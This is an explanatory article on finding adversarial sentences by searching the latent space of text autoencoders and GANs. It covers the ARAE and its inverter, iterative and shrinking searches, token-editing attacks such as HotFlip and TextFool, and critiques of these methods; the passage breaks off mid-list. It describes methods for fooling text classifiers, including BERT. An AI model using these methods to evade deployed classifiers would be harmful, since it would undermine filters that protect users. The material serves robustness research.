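# Adversarial search in the latent space of text autoencoders and generative adversarial networks

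## What does it mean to search a latent space for an adversarial sentence?

A latent space is the continuous vector space from which a generative model produces its output. In a text generator, each point is a list of numbers that the model's decoder turns into a sentence. Adversarial search uses this generator to find mistakes made by another model, called the target, which is usually a classifier. The searcher finds the point that corresponds to an ordinary sentence, moves away from it a little at a time, decodes the new points and feeds the resulting sentences to the target until its output changes. Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) proposed the method for both images and text in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*.

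### Adversarial examples in images and in text

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) defines adversarial examples as ordinary inputs given a small but deliberately worst-case change that leads a model to a wrong answer with high confidence. Its best-known example, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), is a photograph of a panda. Shifting every pixel by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record made an image classifier label the photograph a gibbon. People still see a panda, so the correct label is clear.

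These tiny shifts matter because they add up across many inputs. For a linear model with n inputs and weights of average size m, Goodfellow and colleagues show that shifting every input by ε in the most damaging direction changes the output by εmn. An image has thousands of inputs, but a ten-word sentence has only ten places to make a change, and the smallest change at each is to replace the whole word.

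Text is difficult to perturb because words are not numbers, and even a small edit can change what a sentence means. *Fall of Giants* (2021) notes that adding 1 to "dog" is meaningless, and that dropping one letter turns "I hate you" into "I ate you". In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) point out that readers can see every change to a text and that replacing one word can alter a document's meaning. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) gives the example of a request to describe the hunting behavior of domestic cats, which becomes a different request when "sleeping" replaces "hunting".

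In a user study with 20 participants, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) found that 94% of texts with character-level edits or mild word-level ones (a repeated word, a different verb tense, a singular verb for a plural) stayed understandable and kept their meaning. Deletions, synonyms, negations and changes of word order were less reliable, and some needed checking or filtering. Someone therefore has to read the altered text to check that the original label still fits, which isn't necessary with the panda.

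### Editing tokens

Most attacks on text classifiers edit tokens, the words or characters that the model takes as input. One way to choose the edit is to use the classifier's gradients. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2018) represents each character as a vector with a 1 in the position of that letter and zeros elsewhere. The gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to those vectors estimates how much each possible character flip would raise the loss. One forward and one backward pass are enough to rank all the flips. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a news item about Soweto changed the classifier's prediction from "World" at 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" at 95%.

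Ebrahimi and colleagues found it harder to fool the classifier by replacing whole words. Replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes the classifier's output, but it should, because the meaning changes too. They therefore allowed replacements only between words with the same part of speech and very similar vectors, and did not replace function words. Under those rules, one or two replacements per sentence fooled the classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

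Looser rules and longer texts make word swaps far more effective. In *TextFool*, Jin, Jin and colleagues first replace each word in turn with an "unknown" marker and measure how much the target model's score changes. They then try near-synonyms, starting with the most influential word, until the output changes. This cut one recurrent network's accuracy on film reviews from 89.8% to 0.3% while altering about 5% of the words. Alzantot and colleagues chose their swaps with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the most promising candidates. Changing only "runner" to "racer" in a pair of sentences about a race switched a model's answer from "entailment" to "contradiction". Twenty volunteers also labeled the altered film reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment.

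Researchers still use this approach. In *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text*, Singh, Brownlee and Elawady (2026) reduced a classifier's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8% in their best case. Their attack changed nearly twice as many words as an older word-replacement attack, which reduced accuracy only to 27.6%.

Token editing limits how far a sentence can be reworded. In Singh and colleagues' search, each candidate is a list of positions in the sentence with a new word for each. "Green grapes are very tasty" can become "green apples are highly tasty", which changes the meaning, but it can't become "I love these grapes", because each of the five words can only be replaced in its own position. Other methods also insert and delete words, but they still have to build a rewording out of single edits. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues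 (2025) argue that token-level substitution limits how varied the paraphrases from a leading gradient-based attack can be.

A latent search changes a vector that represents the whole sentence, so several parts of the sentence can change at once. Zhao and colleagues decoded a vector near the one for "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" and got "A man is playing an accordion," which changes the verb form, replaces the guitar and drops the stage. Large language models can rewrite whole sentences too, but Zinkovich and colleagues object that attacks built on them typically depend on heuristic rules or trial and error. In a latent search, an optimizer can adjust the vector instead.

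### Encoders, decoders and generators

An encoder is a network that turns a sentence of any length into a vector of fixed length, so we can measure the geometric distance between the vectors of any two sentences. This distance reflects how similar the sentences are in meaning only if training has made it do so.

A decoder does the reverse of an encoder, turning a vector into a sentence one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the vector and the words so far, and a rule picks one. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same vector always gives the same sentence, whereas random sampling could give a different one on every run. With greedy decoding, a search can therefore test a point in the latent space by testing the one sentence it decodes to.

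An autoencoder consists of an encoder, which turns a sentence into a vector, and a decoder, which turns the vector back into a sentence. Training adjusts both until the decoder can recover the original sentence. The decoder receives only the vector, so the vector has to carry the sentence's content. However, training may never have included the points between the vectors of real sentences, so the decoder's output there remains uncertain.

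A variational autoencoder (VAE) is designed to fill those gaps. Its encoder outputs a distribution, a center with some spread around it, and training pulls these distributions towards one fixed distribution, the prior. Ideally, any point drawn from the prior then decodes into plausible text. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples on a Large Scale with Generative Models* (2020) relies on this property to produce, in theory, an unlimited number of new texts. However, pulling the distributions towards the prior may also lead the decoder to ignore the vector entirely.

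In a generative adversarial network (GAN), a generator turns random noise vectors into synthetic data, and a second network, the critic, learns to tell the synthetic data from the real. The two improve by competing with each other. A GAN has no encoder, so Zhao and colleagues train an extra network, the inverter, to find the noise vector that would have generated an existing sentence. They can then search around that vector. Because words are discrete, they also obstruct the training signal from the critic to the generator. Zhao and colleagues' text model, an adversarially regularized autoencoder (ARAE), avoids this problem by training the GAN to imitate an encoder's vectors instead of words.

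### The search problem

Let f be the target classifier, x the original sentence and z′ its latent vector. Let G stand for everything that turns a latent vector into a sentence. In the formulation of Zhao and colleagues, the search is for the vector z* that solves

minimize ‖z − z′‖ over all z such that f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

The latent adversary is the sentence G(z*), where z* is the point closest to the original point z′ among all those whose sentences change the classifier's output. The distance ‖z* − z′‖ is Δz. A search can't test every point in a continuous space, so it samples points and keeps the nearest one that changes the output. The Δz found this way is an upper bound on the true minimum.

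Measuring closeness in the latent space rather than in the data itself helps the search find realistic examples. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with synthetic data that lie along a curve and a classifier whose boundary is a horizontal line. From a point x below the line, the shortest path across is straight up, but it leaves the curve and ends where no data occur. A latent search follows the curve and crosses the line further away, at a point that could be real data. The same problem is severe for text because most strings of words are not sentences, but a good generator seldom produces such strings.

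The search needs only black-box access to its target, which means that the attacker can submit inputs and see outputs but knows nothing of the model's architecture, parameters or training data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, divides black-box attacks by whether the model returns confidence scores or only the final label. *PivotAttack* (2026) calls the second setting "hard-label" and adds a limit on the number of queries. The condition f(G(z)) ≠ f(x) uses only labels, so it works even against classifiers without gradients, such as random forests. The searcher does, however, have full access to the generator.

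An attacker with access to the decoder can do more with it for images than for text. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) optimizes vectors in the latent space of an image VAE by following gradients from a stand-in classifier back through the decoder. Greedy decoding blocks those gradients for text. As the latent vector z changes, the most probable word stays the same for a while and then switches abruptly to another, so there is no useful gradient.

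### A map with six sentences

An invented example has a two-dimensional latent space and a decoder that can produce only six strings of words. Each string has a center in the space, and every point decodes to the string whose center is nearest. Two classifiers, A and B, label reviews as positive or negative. The original sentence, "The film is good.", is at (0, 0).

| Center | Decoded string | Correct label | Output of A | Output of B | Distance from (0, 0) to its region |
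|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | The film is good. | positive | positive | positive | 0 |
| (−2, 0) | It is a good film. | positive | positive | positive | 1 |
| (0, −2) | I enjoyed the film. | positive | positive | positive | 1 |
| (2, 0) | Nobody could call the film dull. | positive | negative | positive | 1 |
| (0, 3) | The film is bad. | negative | negative | negative | 1.5 |
| (4, 0) | The film the dull of is. | none | negative | negative | 3 |

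A classifier receives sentences, not points on the map, so its boundary on the map runs along the edges between regions. A's boundary passes to the right of the original at distance 1 and above it at distance 1.5. Every point within distance 1 decodes to the original sentence, so A's output can't change there. Just beyond that distance, the search finds three new sentences. Two of them don't change A's output, but "Nobody could call the film dull." turns it negative, perhaps because "dull" is common in bad reviews. The sentence is still praise, so the search has found an error in A, using a rewording that no series of synonym swaps would produce.

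The same search against B, which classifies that sentence correctly, continues past it and stops at 1.5 with "The film is bad." B is right to change its output because the meaning has changed, but the result meets the formal condition just as it did for A. Even a perfect classifier has a nearest changed prediction, as long as the generator can produce sentences of more than one class, so finding one is not evidence that the classifier made a mistake.

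The garbled string causes no problem at its current position. If it were at (0, 2), the search against B would return it at distance 1, and we would learn little about how B handles English.

A valid adversary therefore has to meet three conditions: the sentence must be fluent, people must still give it the same label as the original, and the target's output must change. The search itself enforces only the change of output. Fluency depends on the generator, and keeping the label depends on nearby vectors producing similar sentences, which is not guaranteed. Zhao and colleagues call it an "implicit assumption" that small enough perturbations stay within the same class. They add that gradient attacks on images share this assumption, since a large enough ε can also turn a picture into something else.

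Latent distance has no natural scale, unlike the ε used for images, which can be compared with the precision of a pixel. Anyone can also look at an image and see whether the noise is visible. Whether a latent distance of 1 is small depends entirely on how a particular generator has arranged its sentences, and the only way to find out is to decode some and read them.

Keeping the label is also a weaker requirement than keeping the meaning, so a latent adversary can meet all three requirements for a valid adversary and still be a poor paraphrase. Zhao and colleagues searched near "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach" and decoded "A dog is running down a trail." The correct label stays the same if the classifier names the animal, but not if it names the place. Jin and colleagues require the same meaning as well as the same label, and Zinkovich and colleagues, who study paraphrase, also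 require the core meaning to be preserved.

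## How does an adversarially regularized autoencoder give text a continuous space?

*Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2018) introduced the ARAE, whose GAN works on codes, the vectors that the encoder passes to the decoder. Zhao, Dua and Singh, a separate team with a different Zhao, built their search on the ARAE and added the inverter.

### Why GANs have trouble with words

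A GAN's generator learns from the critic's gradient, which indicates how to change each part of a generated sample to improve its score. If the sample is an image, a small change in the generator's weights slightly changes the pixels, which slightly changes the score.

A text generator computes a score hᵢ for every word i in its vocabulary and then has to choose one word. Kusner and Hernández-Lobato (2016), in *GANS for Sequences of Discrete Elements with the Gumbel-softmax Distribution*, write this choice as

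y = one_hot(argmaxᵢ (hᵢ + gᵢ)),

where each gᵢ is random noise from a Gumbel distribution, and y has a 1 in the position of the chosen word and zeros elsewhere. Suppose "dog" is ahead of "cat" by 0.5 after the noise. Raising the score of "cat" by 0.01 still produces "dog", so the gradient is zero, just as with greedy decoding.

One way around this is reinforcement learning. In *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), the generator's word choices are actions, and the critic's score for the finished sentence is the reward. Most text GANs trained their generators this way, according to *On Accurate Evaluation of GANs for Language Generation* (2018). But *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) points out that an untrained generator's sequences are so bad that they have little chance of getting a positive reward. *ACtuAL* (2017) adds that the estimated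 gradients have high variance, which may rule out long sequences.

Kusner and Hernández-Lobato replaced the hard choice with softmax((h + g)/τ), a blend of all the words that approaches a single word as τ gets smaller. The blend changes smoothly, so gradients can pass through it. They tested this on arithmetic expressions of up to 12 characters, such as x + x − x/x, and some of the output came close to the training data. Zhao, Kim and colleagues still considered making this work for natural language an open problem.

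In an ARAE, the GAN's "real" samples are the encoder's codes for real sentences, and its generator produces imitation codes from noise. Both kinds of code are lists of numbers, so gradients pass through them as they do through pixels. The decoder separately learns to produce text by predicting each word of the original sentence.

### The three training steps

Let enc(x) be the code of a sentence x, gen(z) the code generated from a noise vector z, and crit(c) the critic's score for a code c. The decoder assigns probability p(x | c) to a sentence x given a code c. In the text model of Zhao, Kim and colleagues, the encoder and decoder are LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a sentence one word at a time. The code is the encoder's final state, scaled to length 1. The generator is a small feed-forward network whose outputs lie between −1 and 1.

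Training tries to minimize

reconstruction loss + λ · W(encoded codes, generated codes),

where λ is a weight and W is the Wasserstein-1 distance. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) describes this informally as the minimum cost of moving one distribution's mass until it matches the other, with cost equal to mass times distance. It is useful because it decreases steadily as two distributions approach each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of two distributions that each consist of a single point, a distance t apart. Their Wasserstein distance is t. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which early GANs minimized, has the same value for every t except zero, so it can't guide the points together.

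Each training loop has three steps, using batches of m sentences and m noise vectors.

**Step 1: reconstruction.** The encoder and decoder adjust to reduce

L_rec = −(1/m) Σ log p(xᵢ | enc(xᵢ)).

If the decoder gives each word of a ten-word sentence a probability of 0.9, the whole sentence has a probability of about 0.35 and a loss of about 1.05.

**Step 2: the critic.** The critic adjusts to increase

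L_cri = (1/m) Σ crit(enc(xᵢ)) − (1/m) Σ crit(gen(zᵢ)),

which means giving encoded codes higher scores than generated ones. The algorithm then clips every weight of the critic to between −0.01 and 0.01. For text, the critic trains five times in each loop.

Clipping prevents the critic from increasing L_cri indefinitely by multiplying its scores. The largest possible L_cri equals the Wasserstein distance only if the critic is 1-Lipschitz, which means that the scores of two codes never differ by more than the distance between the codes. Clipping enforces this only roughly and up to a scale factor. *Wasserstein GAN* (2017) calls clipping "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint", but used it in its experiments because it was simple and already worked well. With a loose limit, the critic can take a long time to train. With a very tight one, gradients can vanish and the critic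 loses capacity, according to *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026).

**Step 3: the encoder and generator against the critic.** The critic's weights now stay fixed while the encoder and generator adjust to reduce the same difference:

L_adv = (1/m) Σ crit(enc(xᵢ)) − (1/m) Σ crit(gen(zᵢ)).

The encoder moves its codes towards lower scores and the generator moves its codes towards higher scores, so the two sets of codes approach each other. In an ordinary GAN the real samples are fixed, but here the "real" samples are the encoder's codes, which also move towards the generator's. Zhao, Kim and colleagues found that a simple generator significantly regularizes the encoder.

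The adversarially regularized autoencoder also adds Gaussian noise to its codes early in training and gradually reduces it to zero, so the decoder learns to decode nearby points as well. This noise may account for some of the smoothness usually credited to the GAN. In *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none*, Cífka and colleagues (2018) trained related autoencoders with added noise and with codes on a unit sphere. Their models produced about equally good sentences with and without adversarial training.

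### Why the prior is learned

The older adversarial autoencoder has no generator. Its critic compares the encoder's codes directly with samples from a fixed Gaussian distribution, so the encoder alone has to make the two distributions match. When Zhao, Kim and colleagues tried this model on text, it suffered from mode collapse, generating the same few samples repeatedly. They therefore used a generator to learn the distribution of codes, called the prior, along with the rest of the model.

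The collapse shows up in reverse perplexity, which is the perplexity of a language model trained on generated sentences and tested on real ones. Lower is better, and a model trained on the same few sentences does badly. The fixed-Gaussian autoencoder scored 980, compared with 82.2 for the ARAE and 90.6 for samples from an ordinary language model. However, the ARAE's samples were less fluent than the ordinary language model's. A language model trained on real text had a perplexity of 44.3 on the ARAE's samples and 18.8 on the ordinary language model's.

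Other teams had more success with fixed priors. Cífka and colleagues trained adversarial autoencoders on text with a uniform prior on the unit sphere, although their Gaussian version produced poor samples. Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019) found in *Educating Text Autoencoders* that adversarial autoencoders with a fixed prior trained stably, but sentences sampled from their standard version were also poor. The finding of collapse therefore applies to one setup, and a learned prior is one of several possible remedies.

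### What the theory proves

The GAN compares codes with codes, so no part of the training compares generated sentences with real ones. Zhao, Kim and colleagues prove a connection between the two. If encoded and generated codes have exactly the same distribution, then

TV(model, data) ≤ (2 / log 2) · E[−log p(x | enc(x))].

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the model and the data assign to any set of sentences. The expectation on the right is the average reconstruction loss over the data.

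If the decoder fails to recover a sentence x because another sentence is more probable, then x has a probability of at most 1/2, so its loss is at least log 2. The share of sentences that the decoder gets wrong is therefore at most the average loss divided by log 2. If generated codes have the same distribution as encoded ones, decoding either gives the same mix of sentences, and that mix differs from the data only because of the decoder's errors. The total variation distance between the mix and the data is therefore at most the share of errors.

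This explains why it makes sense to train on the two losses together, but it gives no guarantee for the paper's text model. TV is at most 1, so the bound is informative only if the average loss is below about 0.35. On sentences from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), the ARAE's loss was 2.19, which gives a bound of about 6.3. Even without the factor of 2, which is unnecessary in the argument above, the bound would be about 3.2.

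Training also only approximates the theorem's condition that the distributions of encoded and generated codes be equal. It penalizes the distance between them, which a critic with clipped weights estimates. The theorem also assumes that the decoder returns the most probable whole sentence, but finding that sentence is intractable, so the model uses greedy decoding. Zhao, Kim and colleagues acknowledge the many approximations and leave measuring their effect to future work. They found that the encoded and generated code vectors matched in average length and total variance after several passes through the data, although distributions can agree on both and still differ.

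The bound also does not depend on which sentences have nearby codes. It would stay the same if two unrelated sentences swapped codes and the decoder changed to match. Shen and colleagues prove that a sufficiently powerful autoencoder can reach the same reconstruction loss however it assigns training sentences to a given set of codes. Testing is therefore needed to determine whether nearby codes produce similar sentences.

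### Tests of smoothness

Zhao, Kim and colleagues first checked whether similar sentences had similar codes. They compared the code of each of 250 sentences with the codes of 100 others that were at most five word edits away. The average cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, was much higher for the ARAE than for a plain autoencoder. But the similarity could also be high if all the ARAE's codes were crowded together, including those of unrelated sentences.

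Shen and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking neighbors. For each sentence in a set of Yelp reviews, they found the ten others closest by edit distance and counted how many were also among the nearest by latent distance. The ARAE recovered fewer than 1% of these neighbors, so few that the researchers left it off their graph.

In another test, Zhao, Kim and colleagues swapped words in a sentence, encoded the scrambled version and measured the decoder's loss on the original sentence.

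| Word swaps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, plain autoencoder | 1.06 | 4.51 | 6.61 | 9.14 | 9.97 |
| Loss, ARAE | 2.19 | 4.07 | 5.39 | 6.86 | 7.47 |

The plain autoencoder is better at copying an intact sentence, but the ARAE is better at recovering the original after a single swap. At four swaps, the ARAE's loss is lower by 2.5, which makes the original sentence about 12 times as probable as under the plain autoencoder (taking the losses as natural logarithms). Even then, its probability under the ARAE is typically only about 1 in 1,800.

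In the decoded examples, the ARAE turned scrambled input into more natural sentences than the plain autoencoder did. Given "A woman sunglasses wearing", the plain autoencoder wrote "A woman sunglasses wearing sunglasses", and the ARAE wrote "A woman wearing sunglasses". Given a scrambled version of "Pets galloping down the street", the plain autoencoder produced another jumble, while the ARAE wrote "Pets congregate down the street near a ravine". That sentence is natural, but it changes what the pets are doing and adds a ravine. An adversarial search benefits when the decoder turns damaged codes into real sentences, but not when it invents content.

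The third test was interpolation, decoding points along a straight line between two noise vectors. Zhao, Kim and colleagues give examples but no measurements. In one example, "A lady is outside on a racetrack" is followed by "A lot of people is outdoors in an urban setting", which then repeats for several points. Both sentences are about people outdoors, but the subject and place change in a single step even though the points are evenly spaced.

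The fourth test was offset arithmetic. The team generated a million sentences and used a parser to find each one's main verb, subject and modifier. To change "sleeping" to "walking", they subtracted the average noise vector of the "sleeping" sentences and added the average for the "walking" sentences. They tried six such changes, with success rates from 70% (to "several") to 92% (to "man"). On average, between 67% and 80% of the words in the successful outputs matched the original.

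These success rates come from a lenient test. The decoder sampled 100 sentences from each shifted vector, and one match was enough to count as a success. Some of the sentences were also strange before the shift. In one success, "Some child head a playing plastic with drink" became "Two children playing a head with plastic drink".

Shen and colleagues ran a harder test, in which they encoded real reviews, shifted the codes by the average difference between past-tense and present-tense sentences, and decoded each result once, greedily. The ARAE changed the tense correctly only 17.2% of the time. In "i enjoy hanging out in their hookah lounge", it changed "hookah" to "25th" instead of "enjoy" to "enjoyed". The two tests also differ in their data and in which vectors they move, so the gap between 17.2% and 70–92% isn't due to the decoding alone. But Shen and colleagues' test is closer to a latent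 search, which also starts from a real sentence and decodes each point once.

### Finding the noise vector of a real sentence

Zhao, Dua and Singh need the inverter to find the search's starting point. Written inv(c), it is a feed-forward network that takes a code of 300 numbers and returns a noise vector of 100. They train it after the rest of the model, by minimizing

E_x ‖gen(inv(enc(x))) − enc(x)‖ + E_z [JSD(z, inv(gen(z)))].

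The first term measures the distance between a real sentence's code and the code the generator produces after the inverter maps the original to a noise vector. The second term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between real noise and inverted noise. It keeps the inverter's outputs in the region the generator was trained on, since the generator could produce almost anything from a vector far outside the Gaussian distribution.

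The second term compares distributions, so it doesn't require the inverter to recover each noise vector. An inverter that returned −z for every z would satisfy it perfectly, because a Gaussian centered on zero is symmetric. Only the first term ties a particular sentence to a particular vector. For images, Zhao, Dua and Singh used the L2 distance between each noise vector and the inverter's reconstruction of it, which does require the two to match.

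They also replaced the LSTM encoder with a four-layer convolutional network, which applies filters to short stretches of neighboring words, because it gave more coherent sentences. The decoder is still a single-layer LSTM. They trained the model on SNLI sentences of up to ten words. Zhao, Kim and colleagues used an LSTM encoder in their smoothness tests, so their results may not apply exactly to the model used in the search.

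### The round trip of one sentence

Before the search moves anywhere, the sentence has to pass through all four networks. "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" would make this trip:

| Network | Output | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | code c, 300 numbers | Details of the sentence may be missing from the code |
| Inverter | latent vector z′, 100 numbers | Different codes may get almost the same vector |
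| Generator | new code c̃, 300 numbers | c̃ may differ from c |
| Decoder | a sentence | One wrong word affects all the words after it |

In general, the inverter and generator can't reconstruct a sentence's code exactly. The generator has only 100 inputs, so its outputs form a surface of at most 100 dimensions inside a 300-dimensional space. If a sentence's code is not on that surface, no noise vector reproduces it, and the inverter can at best find a noise vector that the generator maps to a nearby point. Adversarial training moves the encoder's codes towards the surface but doesn't guarantee that they reach it.

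The published examples are consistent with losses of this kind. Zhao, Dua and Singh list five sentences decoded near the one about the guitarist. In all five a man is playing something (an electric guitar, an acoustic guitar, an accordion, an electronic device or an elephant), but none mentions the stage. In five sentences decoded near "Some dogs are running on a deserted beach", the dogs are on a field, path, hill or trail instead. The list doesn't include the sentences decoded from the unmoved vectors, so the stage and the beach could have disappeared either in the round trip or during the search.

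The difference matters because the search compares the classifier's output on decoded sentences with its output on the original. If encoding and decoding alone turn the sentence into "A man is playing an electric guitar", and a classifier's answer depends on the stage, the search will report an adversary at almost zero distance. The six-sentence map didn't have this problem because the original's point was assumed to decode to the original.

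Cífka and colleagues measured the encoder-to-decoder part of the round trip, without an inverter, for an ARAE trained on 200,000 one-sentence news summaries. On BLEU, which scores overlap in short word sequences from 0 to 100, the ARAE scored 72.21 with settings matched to their other models and 18.38 with its default settings. Human raters also scored how well the meaning survived, from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent), with 3 for a reasonably good paraphrase. They gave the matched version 3.35 and the default version 1.48.

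The same matched model did badly when it decoded codes from its generator instead of its encoder. Raters gave these sentences 1.68 out of 5 for fluency, where 1 meant gibberish, compared with 3.56 for its reconstructions. One sample was "The Navy is winning to start the Globe." The search by Zhao, Dua and Singh decodes only codes from the generator, so good reconstruction alone wouldn't be enough. News summaries are probably harder than short SNLI sentences, and Cífka and colleagues suggest that either this or the model's sensitivity to its settings could explain the poor samples.

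Zhao, Dua and Singh acknowledge that an inaccurate inverter can start the search in the wrong part of the latent space. They found that further adjusting the inverted vector for each input, with the GAN fixed, improved the adversarial examples.

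## How does the search around an inverted sentence work, and what did it find?

The search starts from z′, the point the inverter produced. It has no gradient to follow, so Zhao and colleagues try random steps in the latent space, beginning with very short ones. They published a simple version and a faster one, and used the search on three classifiers of sentence pairs and on Google's translation system.

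### Searching in growing shells

The simple version, iterative stochastic search, samples one thin shell around z′ after another. With a trained generator and inverter, it goes through these steps for each sentence x:

1. Record the target's output on the original sentence, y = f(x). Compute z′ and set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw N random vectors whose lengths lie between r and r + Δr. For text, N is 100 and Δr is 0.01.
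3. Add each random vector to z′, decode the result and give the sentence to the target.
4. Keep every sentence for which the target's output differs from y.
5. If there are none, increase r by Δr and go back to step 2.
6. Otherwise, return the sentence whose vector is closest to z′.

Each sample requires one decoding and one query to the target. For the most accurate of the three text classifiers, the average distance to the adversary is 0.26, which is the edge of the 26th shell. With 100 samples per shell, a search that reaches this distance needs about 2,600 queries. With 5,000 samples per shell, the setting for images, it would need 130,000.

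Attacks that edit words need far fewer queries. Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2020), in *OpenAttack*, compared 15 attacks on BERT, a pretrained language model that they had trained to classify film reviews. The six attacks that used the classifier's confidence scores to choose new words averaged between 52 and 242 queries per sentence. Each query also gives these attacks more information, because a confidence score can show that an edit helped even when the label stays the same. *Semantics Preserving Adversarial Attacks* (2019) counts the latent search among methods that "resort to a costly search" and proposes training a model to produce adversarial examples directly.

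A distance of 0.26 is small compared with the typical distance between two random latent vectors, which is about 14. Each vector has 100 coordinates, drawn during training from a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, so its squared length averages 100 and its typical length is about 10. A step of 0.26 is 2.6% of that length and changes each coordinate by only about 0.026.

The nearest adversary may be closer to z′ than the one the search finds. In 100 dimensions, a random step of length r typically moves only about r/10 in any one chosen direction, and the farthest that any of 100 such steps moves in that direction is usually only about r/4. If a flat boundary lay 0.07 from z′, and every vector beyond it changed the target's output, the search would typically find its first adversary about 0.25 away, more than three times as far as the nearest one. Real boundaries are not flat, so the ratio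 will vary, but the Δz from the search can be a very loose upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversary.

### Shrinking the range

The faster version, hybrid shrinking search, starts with a wide range of distances instead of a thin shell. It draws N vectors with lengths between a lower limit l, initially 0, and an upper limit r. If any change the output, the closest one becomes the best adversary so far, its distance becomes the new r, and l returns to 0. If none do, l moves up to the midpoint between l and r, so the next samples cover the outer half more densely. The search stops when the range is narrower than Δr.

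The search then works inwards from r in shells of width Δr. When it finds a closer adversary, that adversary's distance again becomes the new r. The search stops after a fixed number of consecutive shells with no adversary found, and returns the closest one found so far.

Here is how the first phase could go if r starts at 1 and the nearest adversary is at 0.26:

| Round | Distances sampled | Closest adversary found |
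|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0 to 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0 to 0.26 | none |
| 4 | 0.13 to 0.26 | none |
| 5 | 0.195 to 0.26 | none |
| 6 | 0.228 to 0.26 | none |
| 7 | 0.244 to 0.26 | none |

These seven rounds take 700 queries. If the search stops after three empty shells, the second phase adds 300, for a total of 1,000 instead of 2,600. Zhao and colleagues report a speedup of about four times with similar results.

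The example assumes that the sampled lengths are spread evenly over the range, but the published pseudocode requires only that they fall within it. The distribution matters because almost all the volume of a 100-dimensional ball is near its surface. If the search drew points uniformly from the ball, only about one in 38,000 would be within nine tenths of the radius from the center, and the range would shrink very slowly.

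Attacks that edit words can also start from a distant adversarial example and work back toward the original. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) replace up to 30% of a text's words with random synonyms until the label changes. They then restore as many original words as they can while keeping the changed label, and use a genetic algorithm to bring the text's meaning closer to the original's. Like the latent search, this attack needs only the target's labels, but it doesn't need a generator. Maheshwary and colleagues consider this an advantage because GANs are hard to train and require training data.

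### Is the search guaranteed to succeed?

Zhao and colleagues write that both versions "are guaranteed to find an adversary", but the simple search may never end. It stops only when it finds a sentence that changes the target's output. If a classifier labels every pair of sentences "neutral", no sentence will change its output, and the shells will grow forever. The same happens if some sentences would change the classifier's output but the decoder can't produce any of them.

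Even when the decoder can produce an adversary, the search may not find it. If adversaries occupy 1% of a shell, there is a 37% chance that 100 random samples will include none. The loop then moves outwards and never returns to that shell, though larger shells may contain other adversaries.

The hybrid search is sure to end because it has limits on distance and on empty shells. It can reach both limits without finding an adversary, in which case the pseudocode has nothing to return. The guarantee therefore holds only if the decoder can produce an adversary and the random samples include one.

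OpenAttack, software written later by another team, drops the guarantee. In its source code, the version for SNLI draws ten samples per round and changes each coordinate by a random amount of up to 0.05. If no sample succeeds, it doubles that limit, and it stops after six rounds. With 100 coordinates, the typical step is about 0.29 in the first round, which already exceeds 0.26, and about 9.2 in the last, which is nearly the typical length of a noise vector. Adversaries from this version may therefore be much less similar to the original than those from the search in thin shells.

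In a later comparison, Maheshwary and colleagues list the method with a 69.6% success rate against the InferSent classifier on SNLI. Zhao and colleagues report no success rate and did not test InferSent, but one of their own classifiers has a test accuracy of 69.60%. The later comparison may have copied that accuracy by mistake.

### When the starting point is already wrong

Encoding and decoding alone can change a sentence enough to alter the target's label, as in the guitarist example. Almost every sample in the first shell then decodes to the same changed sentence, so the simple search returns it after 100 queries with a Δz below 0.01.

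That distance measures nothing about the classifier. One more query would detect this problem. The search could decode z′, give the sentence to the target, and exclude the case if the label already differs from y.

The other version of the attack in OpenAttack, for film reviews, relies entirely on this failure. It encodes the sentence with some added noise, decodes it, and returns the result if the label has changed. It takes no steps in the latent space. When Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on film reviews, it succeeded on 41% of them with an average of 2.0 queries. That is too few for a search, so these successes probably come from bad reconstructions alone.

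The sentences had also lost most of their meaning. A sentence encoder measured their average similarity to the originals at 0.26, while the six word-level attacks that used confidence scores all reached at least 0.82. These figures are for OpenAttack's model for film reviews, not the original SNLI model, but they show how successful an attack can appear when the autoencoder fails to copy its input.

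Some published SNLI examples may have the same cause. *CAT-Gen* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows the method turning "two friends waiting for a family together" into "the two workers are married", and says that the method's output tends to be unrelated to the input. Its other example starts from "a girl is playing at a looking man", which is so odd that it may itself be a reconstruction. *AdvExpander* (2020) suggests that results may also be poor because the original dataset is too small for the inverter to learn a smooth latent space.

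### Three classifiers of sentence pairs

Zhao and colleagues tested the search on textual entailment, where a classifier labels a pair of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" if it does neither. For example, "Children smiling and waving at camera" entails "There are children present" and contradicts "The kids are frowning".

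The search kept the premise fixed and changed only the hypothesis. It had three targets:

- The embedding classifier averages the vectors of a sentence's words, so it ignores their order. It was right on 62.0% of test pairs.
- The LSTM classifier reads the words in sequence and was right on 69.6%.
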